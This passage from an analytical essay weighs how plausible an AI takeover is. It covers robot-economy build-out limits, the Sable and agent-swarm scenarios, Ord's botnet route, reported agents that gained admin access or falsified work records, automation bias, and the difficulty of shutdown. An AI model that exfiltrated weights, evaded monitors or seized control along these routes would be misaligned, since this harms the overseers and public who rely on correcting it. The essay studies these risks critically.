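| Some output consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder says these results are in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought. The agreement is limited support because full automation is itself in dispute. The calculation shows what would follow if robots could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, but it is not evidence that they will soon be able to.

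The figures also describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production from today's level to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units.

The power the robots would need depends heavily on how much computing each one requires. Binder allows 1 kilowatt for each robot and uses Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power that matches a human brain. At that estimate, one 12-kilowatt server could run about 30 robots, so 55 million robots and their servers would draw about 77 gigawatts, or about 2% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world generates on average. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing,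 the total would be over 2,200 gigawatts, nearly two-thirds of the world's electricity.

### What could hold it up

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that making more of one advanced product requires making more of everything that goes into it. In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, she accepts that AI will soon outsmart people but expects a robot revolution to take decades, because somebody has to move materials and approve plans. She notes that the physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next particle collider.

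Binder's method answers the first half of this objection, since it counts the whole chain behind every product, but it does much less to answer the second half. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but thinks some country would always allow it, because the profits would be enormous and a two-year lead would mean four times the production. He may be right about the long run, but a delay of a few years would be the main obstacle for an AI that needs a machine economy within that time.

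Chips may also be harder to scale than the tables suggest. A reader of Binder's series argued that the chip industry is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to deliver, that more money might not speed its growth. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but said he hadn't looked into this in detail and that his data might hide the bottleneck inside a larger industry. That seems a serious gap, because a missing component can stop production even when it is a tiny part of a factory's costs.

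Humanoid robots contain precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's entire output of reducers would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, but they expect suppliers to expand because reducers are far easier to make than chips.

Binder also argues that if machines can't do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because everyone who loses a job to machines can move to the remaining tasks. This works only if they can learn those tasks and live near them, which Lee's examples make doubtful. In the meantime, the economy would be growing very fast but would still need people to run.

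### The build-out in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario with a machine economy is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels. By 2030 people are in the way of further expansion, and it kills them.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh accepts that such a machine collective is possible but considers this ending highly unrealistic. He complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then two or three vague paragraphs to how everyone dies. He thinks they treat the physical world like a chessboard, where the better mind wins whatever the details. In his view, just hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time.

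Copper figures mostly support his timing. People have mined about 800 million tonnes, according to Binder's series, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes, and mines produce about 23 million a year.

| Copper mining | Time to extract 800 million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Stays at today's rate | 35 years |
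| Doubles every five years | 13 years |
| Doubles every year from now on | Just under 5 years |

Known copper reserves of 980 million tonnes would cover this, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. The time needed depends on how fast mining can expand. Robots alone would need much less copper. Even at an assumed 10 kilograms each, 55 million humanoids would use about nine days of world copper production.

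Denain and Rivière report that a new factory takes six to nine months to build at best in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and at least as many to run them. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. An AI that killed everyone in 2030 would probably have fewer humanoids than the workers it had lost, although other machines could do some of the work.

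Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligence would build things faster than usual. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, summarising his case from an interview, says governments and companies would convert car factories to make robots, much as they converted factories in wartime. Superintelligent systems in data centres would then steer today's best robots as they welded and screwed parts together, or coach unskilled workers through the job by phone. The result would be a robot economy within months.

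Parts of this have precedents. Ford converted a very large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. During the Second World War, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year at its fastest, doubling every five or six months, and synthetic rubber production grew slightly faster. But doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year, faster than any wartime case that Denain and Rivière list. Even with wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

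Those surges relied on human managers and workers, and Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out both superintelligent planning and robots that build robots. Nobody has data on how much either would help. Better planning could cut waste and idle time, and it might find a design that needs fewer scarce parts. But it would have to help enormously for a build-out to be complete enough to replace people by 2030, so Kaveh's case against that date is strong. His extension of the claim to "probably ever" is much harder to defend on these grounds, because ten more years of annual doubling would bring a thousandfold increase.

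### What physics forbids

Physics rules out endless growth on Earth. Sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at a rate of very roughly 85,000 terawatts, about 24,000 times the world's electricity generation. If electricity use doubled every year from today's level, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 15 years, and waste heat would become a problem sooner. Still, this limit is far above what a machine economy would need to replace human workers.

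Mining also has something like a physical barrier. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times the size of today's would be mining ore close to that grade, and would have to recycle more copper or use aluminium instead.

No physical law requires a machine to take months to copy itself. Some bacteria do it in about 20 minutes, so Cotra doesn't want to rule out a route that skips factories full of humanoids, in which a superintelligence designs tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce. But bacteria don't make computer chips, and no one knows how to design something that can both make chips and copy itself that quickly.

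The laws that govern atoms in ordinary materials are well known, but an AI trying to work out such a design by calculation alone could solve the equations exactly only for small systems. Writing out the state of just 28 electrons directly, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists use approximations instead. The cost of a common cheap one grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of a more accurate one with the fourth power. If the two take 1 minute and 100 minutes for 100 electrons (illustrative figures), they scale like this on the same computer:

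| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A million times as much computing power would let the more accurate method handle only about 32 times as many electrons. A cleverer AI might find better approximations, and quantum computers may eventually help with some of these problems. But how much the approximations can improve depends on the mathematics, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee large gains.

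Calculation also can't supply facts about a particular object. Even with a perfect theory of silicon, somebody would still have to measure which impurities are in the next batch from the refinery.

This makes it very unlikely that an AI could design a self-copying machine in secret and have it work the first time. An AI could still develop one by experiment, as human engineers do. Researchers can already use rough calculations to narrow thousands of candidate materials to a handful worth making. But the AI would need a laboratory, suppliers, and robots or people to make and test those materials, and it would have to wait for the results.

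## Scenarios and historical precedents for seizing power

An AI that still needed human workers would have to control them, perhaps through their governments and armies. No AI has ever done this. People who think it could happen argue from hypothetical step-by-step scenarios and from historical cases in which a small group overpowered a much larger one.

### What a scenario can show

A good scenario shows a path to takeover in which each step is possible and makes the next one possible. That is a fair answer to someone who can't imagine how software could defeat an army. It doesn't show that the path is likely, because each added step is another that could fail.

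Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but it tends to make it more convincing to readers. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off, and gave the higher figure, even though both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Vivid detail may make an AI takeover story more credible in the same way.

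Sceptics can make the reverse mistake of dismissing every route to takeover because one scenario has a fatal flaw. If ten independent routes each had a 3% chance of success (invented figures), the chance that at least one would work would be about 26%. Real routes aren't independent, though, because they share many steps. Nearly all of them require the AI to stay hidden for a while, so better monitoring would make most of them harder.

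An AI would also have to decide whether to try. According to *A Framework for Thinking About AI Power Seeking*, classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI has to compare a risky attempt with continuing to cooperate. If it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60, it has a reason to try only if it puts its chance of success above 60%. A careful AI would therefore probably reject a plan with several steps that could easily fail, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't especially careful.

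### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, tell one of the best-known stories in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, has built a model named Sable:

1. Galvanic lets Sable work on hard mathematical problems overnight, using 200,000 chips.
2. In reasoning that the staff can't read, Sable concludes that it would get more of what it wants without Galvanic's control. It steers its own training so that later copies keep this aim.
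3. Copies working for Galvanic's customers smuggle out the model's weights and start an unmonitored copy elsewhere.
4. That copy gets money, recruits people and quietly hinders rival AI projects.
5. A disease that Sable has designed spreads around the world. Survivors rely on AI for treatments and build robots to replace lost workers. (Weakest link)
6. Sable becomes superintelligent, designs tiny machines that copy themselves, and no longer needs people.

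Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable scenario as an illustration, not a forecast of the details. They think people can predict the outcome without knowing the route, just as a novice can predict losing to a chess program without knowing its moves. But the chess program is far stronger than the novice from the first move, while Sable becomes superintelligent only in the last step, so the comparison doesn't establish that the earlier steps would succeed.

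Some of the early steps have partial real counterparts. Agents have tried to falsify records of their own work, and models have become much better at simplified tests of self-copying. The fifth step is harder to believe. The disease would have to behave as planned the first time, and investigators would have to miss its origin. It would also kill some of the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, keep AI supplied with chips and power. Robots could take over the survivors' jobs only if capable robots already existed or factories could make them quickly.

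### From an AI company to an army

In another scenario, people install the AI in positions of power themselves. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes an outline that Cotra wrote after she had investigated the July attack:

1. An AI company hands more and more of its work to AI agents.
2. A rogue swarm of agents comes to control the company's operations and the development of its next systems.
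3. Governments and armies come to depend fully on those systems. (Weakest link)
4. The swarm uses this dependence to seize hard power, meaning physical force.

Ryan Greenblatt, Carl Shulman and others have described similar routes. Steckler cites a post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary. In the most common version, an army builds drones and other weapons and puts AI in control of them, and the AI then seizes them.

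This path avoids several problems in the story of Sable, because the AI doesn't have to escape, raise money or build weapons. The first step is already under way, and in July agents briefly had administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. But controlling a company would take much more, because the staff would have to keep training, testing and selling new models without noticing that the swarm had corrupted them.

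The third step is weaker still, because people can depend on an AI without being controlled by it. An army that let AI plan its supplies would be in serious trouble if the AI stopped working, but its soldiers would still have their rifles. The AI could command force only if it controlled the weapons directly or soldiers kept obeying its orders.

### Taking power without robots

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes a way an AI could take power without robots. He observes that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them, rather than through their own physical strength. An AI that could persuade or coerce people might do the same.

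Ord's early steps use methods that human criminals have already tried. One of them is a botnet, a network of computers that somebody has hacked and controls remotely. The examples in this table are not Ord's:

| What the AI does | What people have done |
|---|---|
| Hides copies on insecure computers | Computer worms have copied themselves to millions of machines |
| Assembles a botnet | Criminals run botnets and rent them out |
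| Steals money | North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in one theft in 2025 |
| Pays, persuades or blackmails helpers | Americans have hosted laptops for North Koreans who posed as remote workers in the United States |
| Turns this into power over major states (weakest link) | No precedent by these means |

Ord thinks that at the fourth step the AI would be about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld but harder to eliminate. He calls the last step more speculative and suggests that the AI could improve itself, develop new weapons, or blackmail leaders and promise them future power.

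The first two steps also differ in the hardware they need. A worm is a small program that can run on almost any computer. If a model's weights took up a terabyte (an invented but plausible size), the model would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hacked home computers could store pieces of such a model or send out attack traffic, but they couldn't run it at a useful speed. The AI would need access to data centres, whose owners track their electricity bills and might notice the extra use.

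An AI that worked through a human leader would depend on that person's loyalty, and banks could freeze its money once they knew whose it was. Even Vladimir Putin, who controls a large state with a nuclear arsenal, has had great trouble imposing his will on a neighbouring country. In response to the practical difficulties, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see nothing unusual.

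In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat the combined forces of the world if it aimed to. He thinks this holds even if each system is only about as capable as a person, since there could be a great many of them. The scenario therefore depends less on superhuman genius, but it requires more computing power. That many systems would need a large number of chips, and the companies and governments that own the chips would have to overlook what the systems were doing.

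An older doubt, that AI would never learn to influence people well, has aged badly now that AI systems out-perform professional canvassers.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a more specific warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a swarm as misaligned as the July agents but more capable might be only 6 to 12 months away from "taking over the entire internet" with a botnet that is hard to remove. That would be between March and September 2027.

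He gives no probability and doesn't explain how he arrived at the dates. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is enormous but well short of a takeover. Even $500 billion would be less than half a percent of a year's world output. An American government estimate put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack, often called the costliest cyberattack in history, at about $10 billion.

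"Taking over the entire internet" is harder to interpret. The nearest precedent is probably the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control. It infected a tenth of the 60,000 computers then online, according to a widely quoted rough estimate, and system administrators had it under control within days. The internet is now far bigger and more varied, so no single flaw would give access to all of it. But a swarm of agents could look for new flaws as people fixed the old ones, which the worm couldn't do, and this might make the swarm persistent in a way that earlier attacks were not.

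Amodei expects the damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without adequate safeguards. He made a larger claim in January, when he asked readers to imagine millions of superhumanly fast AI systems as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. That claim assumes an extremely capable AI and does not specify how it would take over, whereas the September warning concerns AI not much more capable than the July agents.

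In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and rules that slowed everyone down might help it keep its lead. He acknowledges that critics have accused the company of hype and of trying to shape regulation to suit itself.

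### Why armies are hard to capture

Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the American military, was once responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that a swarm of agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

He thinks a violent takeover could happen only if AI wanted it, AI was physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people were careless enough to let it happen. He grants the first condition for the sake of argument and sees three ways to meet the other two: taking over existing weapons, making new ones, or getting armed forces not to fight.

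The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its aircraft, ships and tanks, which are generally under guard and disconnected from the internet. Even the drones that the military describes as "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow software, not general-purpose models. People also have to switch on small drones and load larger ones onto catapults before they can fly. Before AI could take control of the military, much of this equipment would have to be replaced with technology that doesn't exist yet.

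Steckler doubts that it would do so quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Building new weapons in secret would also take time. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out, both with a government's full support. An AI could presumably work faster than a defence ministry, but it would still have to obtain materials and test what it made.

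One forum discussion, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes a scenario in which AI secretly rules one country through human puppets while it builds robots there. Even this sympathetic account says the AI is most vulnerable to outside attack during this build-up. The build-up also gives other AI systems time to take over other countries.

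Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he considers the worst case improbable because AI would have to overcome all of them over several years, while people grew more alert to the danger. He also thinks that dramatic takeover stories could put off the officials who need to deal with badly controlled military AI now. That concern has no bearing on whether the stories are true, though it may be good advice about persuasion.

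His evidence against a military takeover is strong for the next few years but weaker over a longer period, because it comes mostly from an army under little pressure to change. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) argues that armies will let AI make some decisions because armies without it will lose to armies that have it. The cavalry also fits this argument, since the horses disappeared within a few years once the United States was at war. Both armies in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between pilots and drones, are now experimenting with fully autonomous weapons, according to Roth's *AI weapons systems are already here*.

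AI can also influence the use of force without controlling a weapon. Roth, a human rights lawyer, writes that an Israeli system named Lavender picked out suspected Hamas fighters in Gaza from patterns in their phone use. Officers were supposed to check each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes its systems as tools for analysts. If Roth's account is right, an army can have a person approve every decision and still lose most of that person's judgement. However, the system disobeyed no one and gave commanders the targets they were asking for.

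People don't always defer to machines. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on as a real attack, although Infobae notes that his orders required him to. An AI that wanted to start a war by deception would have to deceive people like him, which would be easier if armies no longer gave them time to think.

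### What extinction would require

In a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American research organisation RAND examined the stronger claim that AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer and colleagues tested whether anyone could describe a case in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They considered nuclear war, disease and deliberate damage to the climate. They found that causing extinction by any of these routes would be extremely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, but they couldn't rule it out.

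According to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, written by a RAND scientist, causing human extinction "wouldn't be that easy" for an AI, which would need to meet four conditions. It would have to have extinction as an objective and control the physical systems that pose the threat. It would also have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would have to survive without human maintenance, since it would still have to find the remaining survivors after society collapsed.

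The first requirement seems too strict. Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't aim at extinction, but it would pursue its goal even if everyone died as a result. The fourth requirement is well supported, because AI depends on so much human work.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND looked at the wrong stage. The group argues that an AI that already had control could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides with little technology, and could take billions of years to carry out its plan. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the RAND study to dismiss AI risk altogether, but it assumes that AI has gained control and can keep it, which Steckler disputes.

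### Cortés and Pizarro

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, used both cases in a 2020 essay to argue that a small group with modest advantages can sometimes take over a large region.

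The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the Spanish victories over the Aztecs and Incas mainly to disease, divisions among the native peoples, and steel weapons. He thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. Smallpox killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population before the final siege, in which fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs. The Incas had just fought a civil war, and many of their subjects joined the Spanish.

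Restall rejects the idea that the Spanish won because they were cleverer. They had practised capturing the enemy's ruler for decades in the Caribbean, so even this seemingly brilliant move was routine. Experience did matter, since Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico.

An AI might be able to recruit allies, as the Spanish did. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and a government or company might likewise help an AI to defeat a rival. In other ways, an AI would be in a weaker position than the Spanish, who brought their weapons with them and received reinforcements from places the Aztecs couldn't attack. An AI would start on its opponents' territory, on computers that they own and supply with electricity.

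Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Cortés lost more than half of his Spanish soldiers in one night in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital. He could rebuild his army because the Tlaxcalans took him in.

Disease doesn't explain Kokotajlo's third example, Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of Malacca in 1511. He took the rich trading port, in what is now Malaysia, with little more than a thousand men. The Portuguese had ships armed with heavy cannon and mostly took ports they could reach by sea. They didn't conquer the large states inland. An AI with a great advantage in hacking might similarly dominate computer networks without being able to govern the countries around them.

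### Coups

A coup resembles the scenario in which AI captures an army, because in both cases those seizing power use an organisation that already exists. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. A few hundred people can take over a country of millions without special intelligence or weapons.

Coup plotters rely on rank and on what other soldiers expect. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join the side they think will win. Plotters therefore rush to the radio station to announce that they are already in charge. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle told conscripts in a broadcast not to obey them. Many soldiers heard him on their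 own transistor radios, and the revolt collapsed within days.

An AI that controlled a country's communications could forge both kinds of message. Although it would have no rank, it might impersonate people who did. But officers can check a suspicious order in person. Each country also has its own chain of command, and a successful coup in one would alert the other governments.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. The Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011 after his army made clear that it would not fire on protesters. Roth argues that killer robots "would have had no such qualms" and might have kept him in power. Armed robots would therefore remove this safeguard, whether a human dictator or an AI controlled them.

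### Humans and other apes

The broadest comparison is with human power over other apes. Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks whether people could lose control to more intelligent machines in the same way.

Intelligence probably matters more here than in the other cases, but individual cleverness is only part of it. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, and much better at learning from others. Adults are far better than toddlers at all of these tasks, but for most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people lived in small groups that didn't dominate the planet. Farming, writing and states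 came late, after many generations had added to what earlier ones knew.

AI systems may have an advantage over early humans, because they learn from what people have already written and can copy files to one another in seconds. They wouldn't need the 300,000 years that humans took to build up their knowledge. But people also have more control over AI than apes had over the first humans. People build AI systems, and can study them, retrain them or cut off their power for as long as they control the training and the power supply.

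## What people hand over to AI, and whether they can take it back

An AI would only have to seize the power that people had not already given it. People still own the computers and supply the electricity, but they are handing AI systems more of the work of companies, governments and armies. Some of these systems give advice, which a person can ignore, while others make decisions that take effect unless somebody steps in.

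### How much authority AI has now

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are shares of companies, so they don't show what the agents are allowed to do without approval.

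AI developers have gone further. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. People still choose what to build, but they probably can't closely read every line of that much code.

Governments let software make decisions long before today's AI. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, often without human review. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of the fully automated decisions and found that 93% were wrong. The system was crude, but it could do great harm because officials had let it make the decisions. The AI system Diella, by contrast, has little clear authority. Albania's prime minister named it minister for public procurement in 2025, but the formal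 decree made him responsible for it.

Much military use of AI is for office work. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok. Militaries have given computers in weapons more authority than this for decades. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in the Iraq war misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every shot.

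In November, AI executives argued publicly about how much more people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a clash over whether humans should willingly step aside. Amodei replied that it was absurd to attribute that idea to him. His post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, says that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguishes such governance from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. The Straits Times points out that in February he had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

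Amodei's distinction works well for any single task. It is less clear that people would still govern in a meaningful sense if AI did nearly all the tasks of governing.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues developed this worry into an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. The argument goes roughly like this:

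1. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have no vote.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
3. Companies and states that refuse to use the substitute lose ground to those that accept it.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. Companies that earn their money from AI, for example, can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-written media can shape what voters want.
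6. People eventually lack the money, skills and institutions they would need to reverse the process.

Every decision along the way can be sensible for the person who makes it, which makes the process hard to oppose.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial parallel. Their governments can raise money without taxing citizens much, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable, though they disagree about how strong the effect is. But no country has yet replaced most of its workforce with machines, so the parallel supports the fourth step but doesn't show how far it would go.

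In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) imagines a superintelligence that tricks people into building it power stations and chip factories, and notes that people are already doing this. After a century of growing dependence, the superintelligence switches itself off, and most people die within months because they can no longer feed themselves. Stock does not believe in such doomsday scenarios himself. People have ordinary commercial reasons to build data centres, so their enthusiasm is not evidence of a plot. But his story does show that dependence could be dangerous even if people kept the legal right to switch everything off.

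### Can owners, voters and courts reverse it?

People could take back control from an AI by cancelling a contract as its owners, changing a government as voters, or getting a court to strike down a decision. For this to work, Sienicki and Sienicki say, people would have to keep real decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

Companies sometimes take back work they have handed to AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again. It could do so easily because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

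Courts can also help people take back control, but slowly. From 2015, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. The scheme affected more than 400,000 people. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later repaid the money. The concession took four years even though the calculation was easy to explain, and a neural network's decision may be much harder to challenge.

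Skills can fade as well. A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, the doctors lost some of their ability to find growths without it within months.

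Retired people are a good counterexample to the idea that influence depends on work. They supply little labour, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in states that still need workers and soldiers, and that nobody knows how long elections would protect a population the state didn't need at all. That seems to be the main open question. Their argument identifies a real pressure, but doesn't show that it would defeat a determined electorate.

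### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Taking back a decision also requires somebody to notice that it was wrong. For decades, psychologists have measured the tendency to trust a machine too much, which they call automation bias.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without help responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to catch. Others had a computer that usually alerted them to these events, and they responded to only 59% of the ones it missed. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

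Experts do better, but not by enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. The researchers had made some of its suggestions wrong on purpose. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
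| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Better AI makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because people are bad at spotting rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search images for a target. They missed 16% of targets when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI decisions behave similarly, they will miss 16 errors from a system that makes 100 in 1,000 decisions, and three from a system that makes ten. The better system is still safer overall, but reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. This is a particular problem if an AI is misbehaving deliberately, since it could do so rarely and choose when.

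Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies may make flawed systems look acceptable. His criticism applies best to a lone official who approves a long queue of recommendations. Two independent reviewers with enough time would presumably catch more errors, but they would also cost more, and agencies usually buy these systems to save money.

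Developers increasingly use AI to oversee agents that take thousands of actions an hour. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. An AI monitor can keep up with that many actions, but people then have to check the monitor, which might share the weaknesses of the system it watches.

### Switching a system off

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence. Besides familiar escape routes, they quote a suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Today's systems are easier to stop, but even they have no single off switch.

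A widely used model runs as many copies in several data centres, which may belong to different companies. To stop it completely, its developer would have to:

- find every copy and end the programs that run it
- cancel the passwords and keys that its agents use
- secure the stored weights so that nobody restarts it
- look for ordinary scripts that agents have left running, which don't need the model any more

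A developer can do all this only for copies it controls. If it has published a model's weights, anyone may have saved a copy, and no one can recall those copies.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. The update had nothing to do with AI, but it shows what can happen when software stops suddenly and the organisations that rely on it have no good fallback.

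Customers may also object to losing a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people complained that it restored the model for paying users within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment to the model kept it available for another six months, without any action by the model itself.

Dependence therefore changes how sure an official must be before ordering a shutdown. If a shutdown costs C, and leaving a dangerous system running costs L, a shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above

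C / L

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system would cause $100 billion in losses if it were dangerous and left running. If a shutdown costs $1 billion, a 1% chance that the system is dangerous justifies it. If hospitals and banks have come to rely on the system and a shutdown costs $20 billion, the chance has to be at least 20%. Regular drills and working backups lower the cost of a shutdown, so they make it easier to act on weak evidence, which may be the only kind available in time.

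### What the rules require

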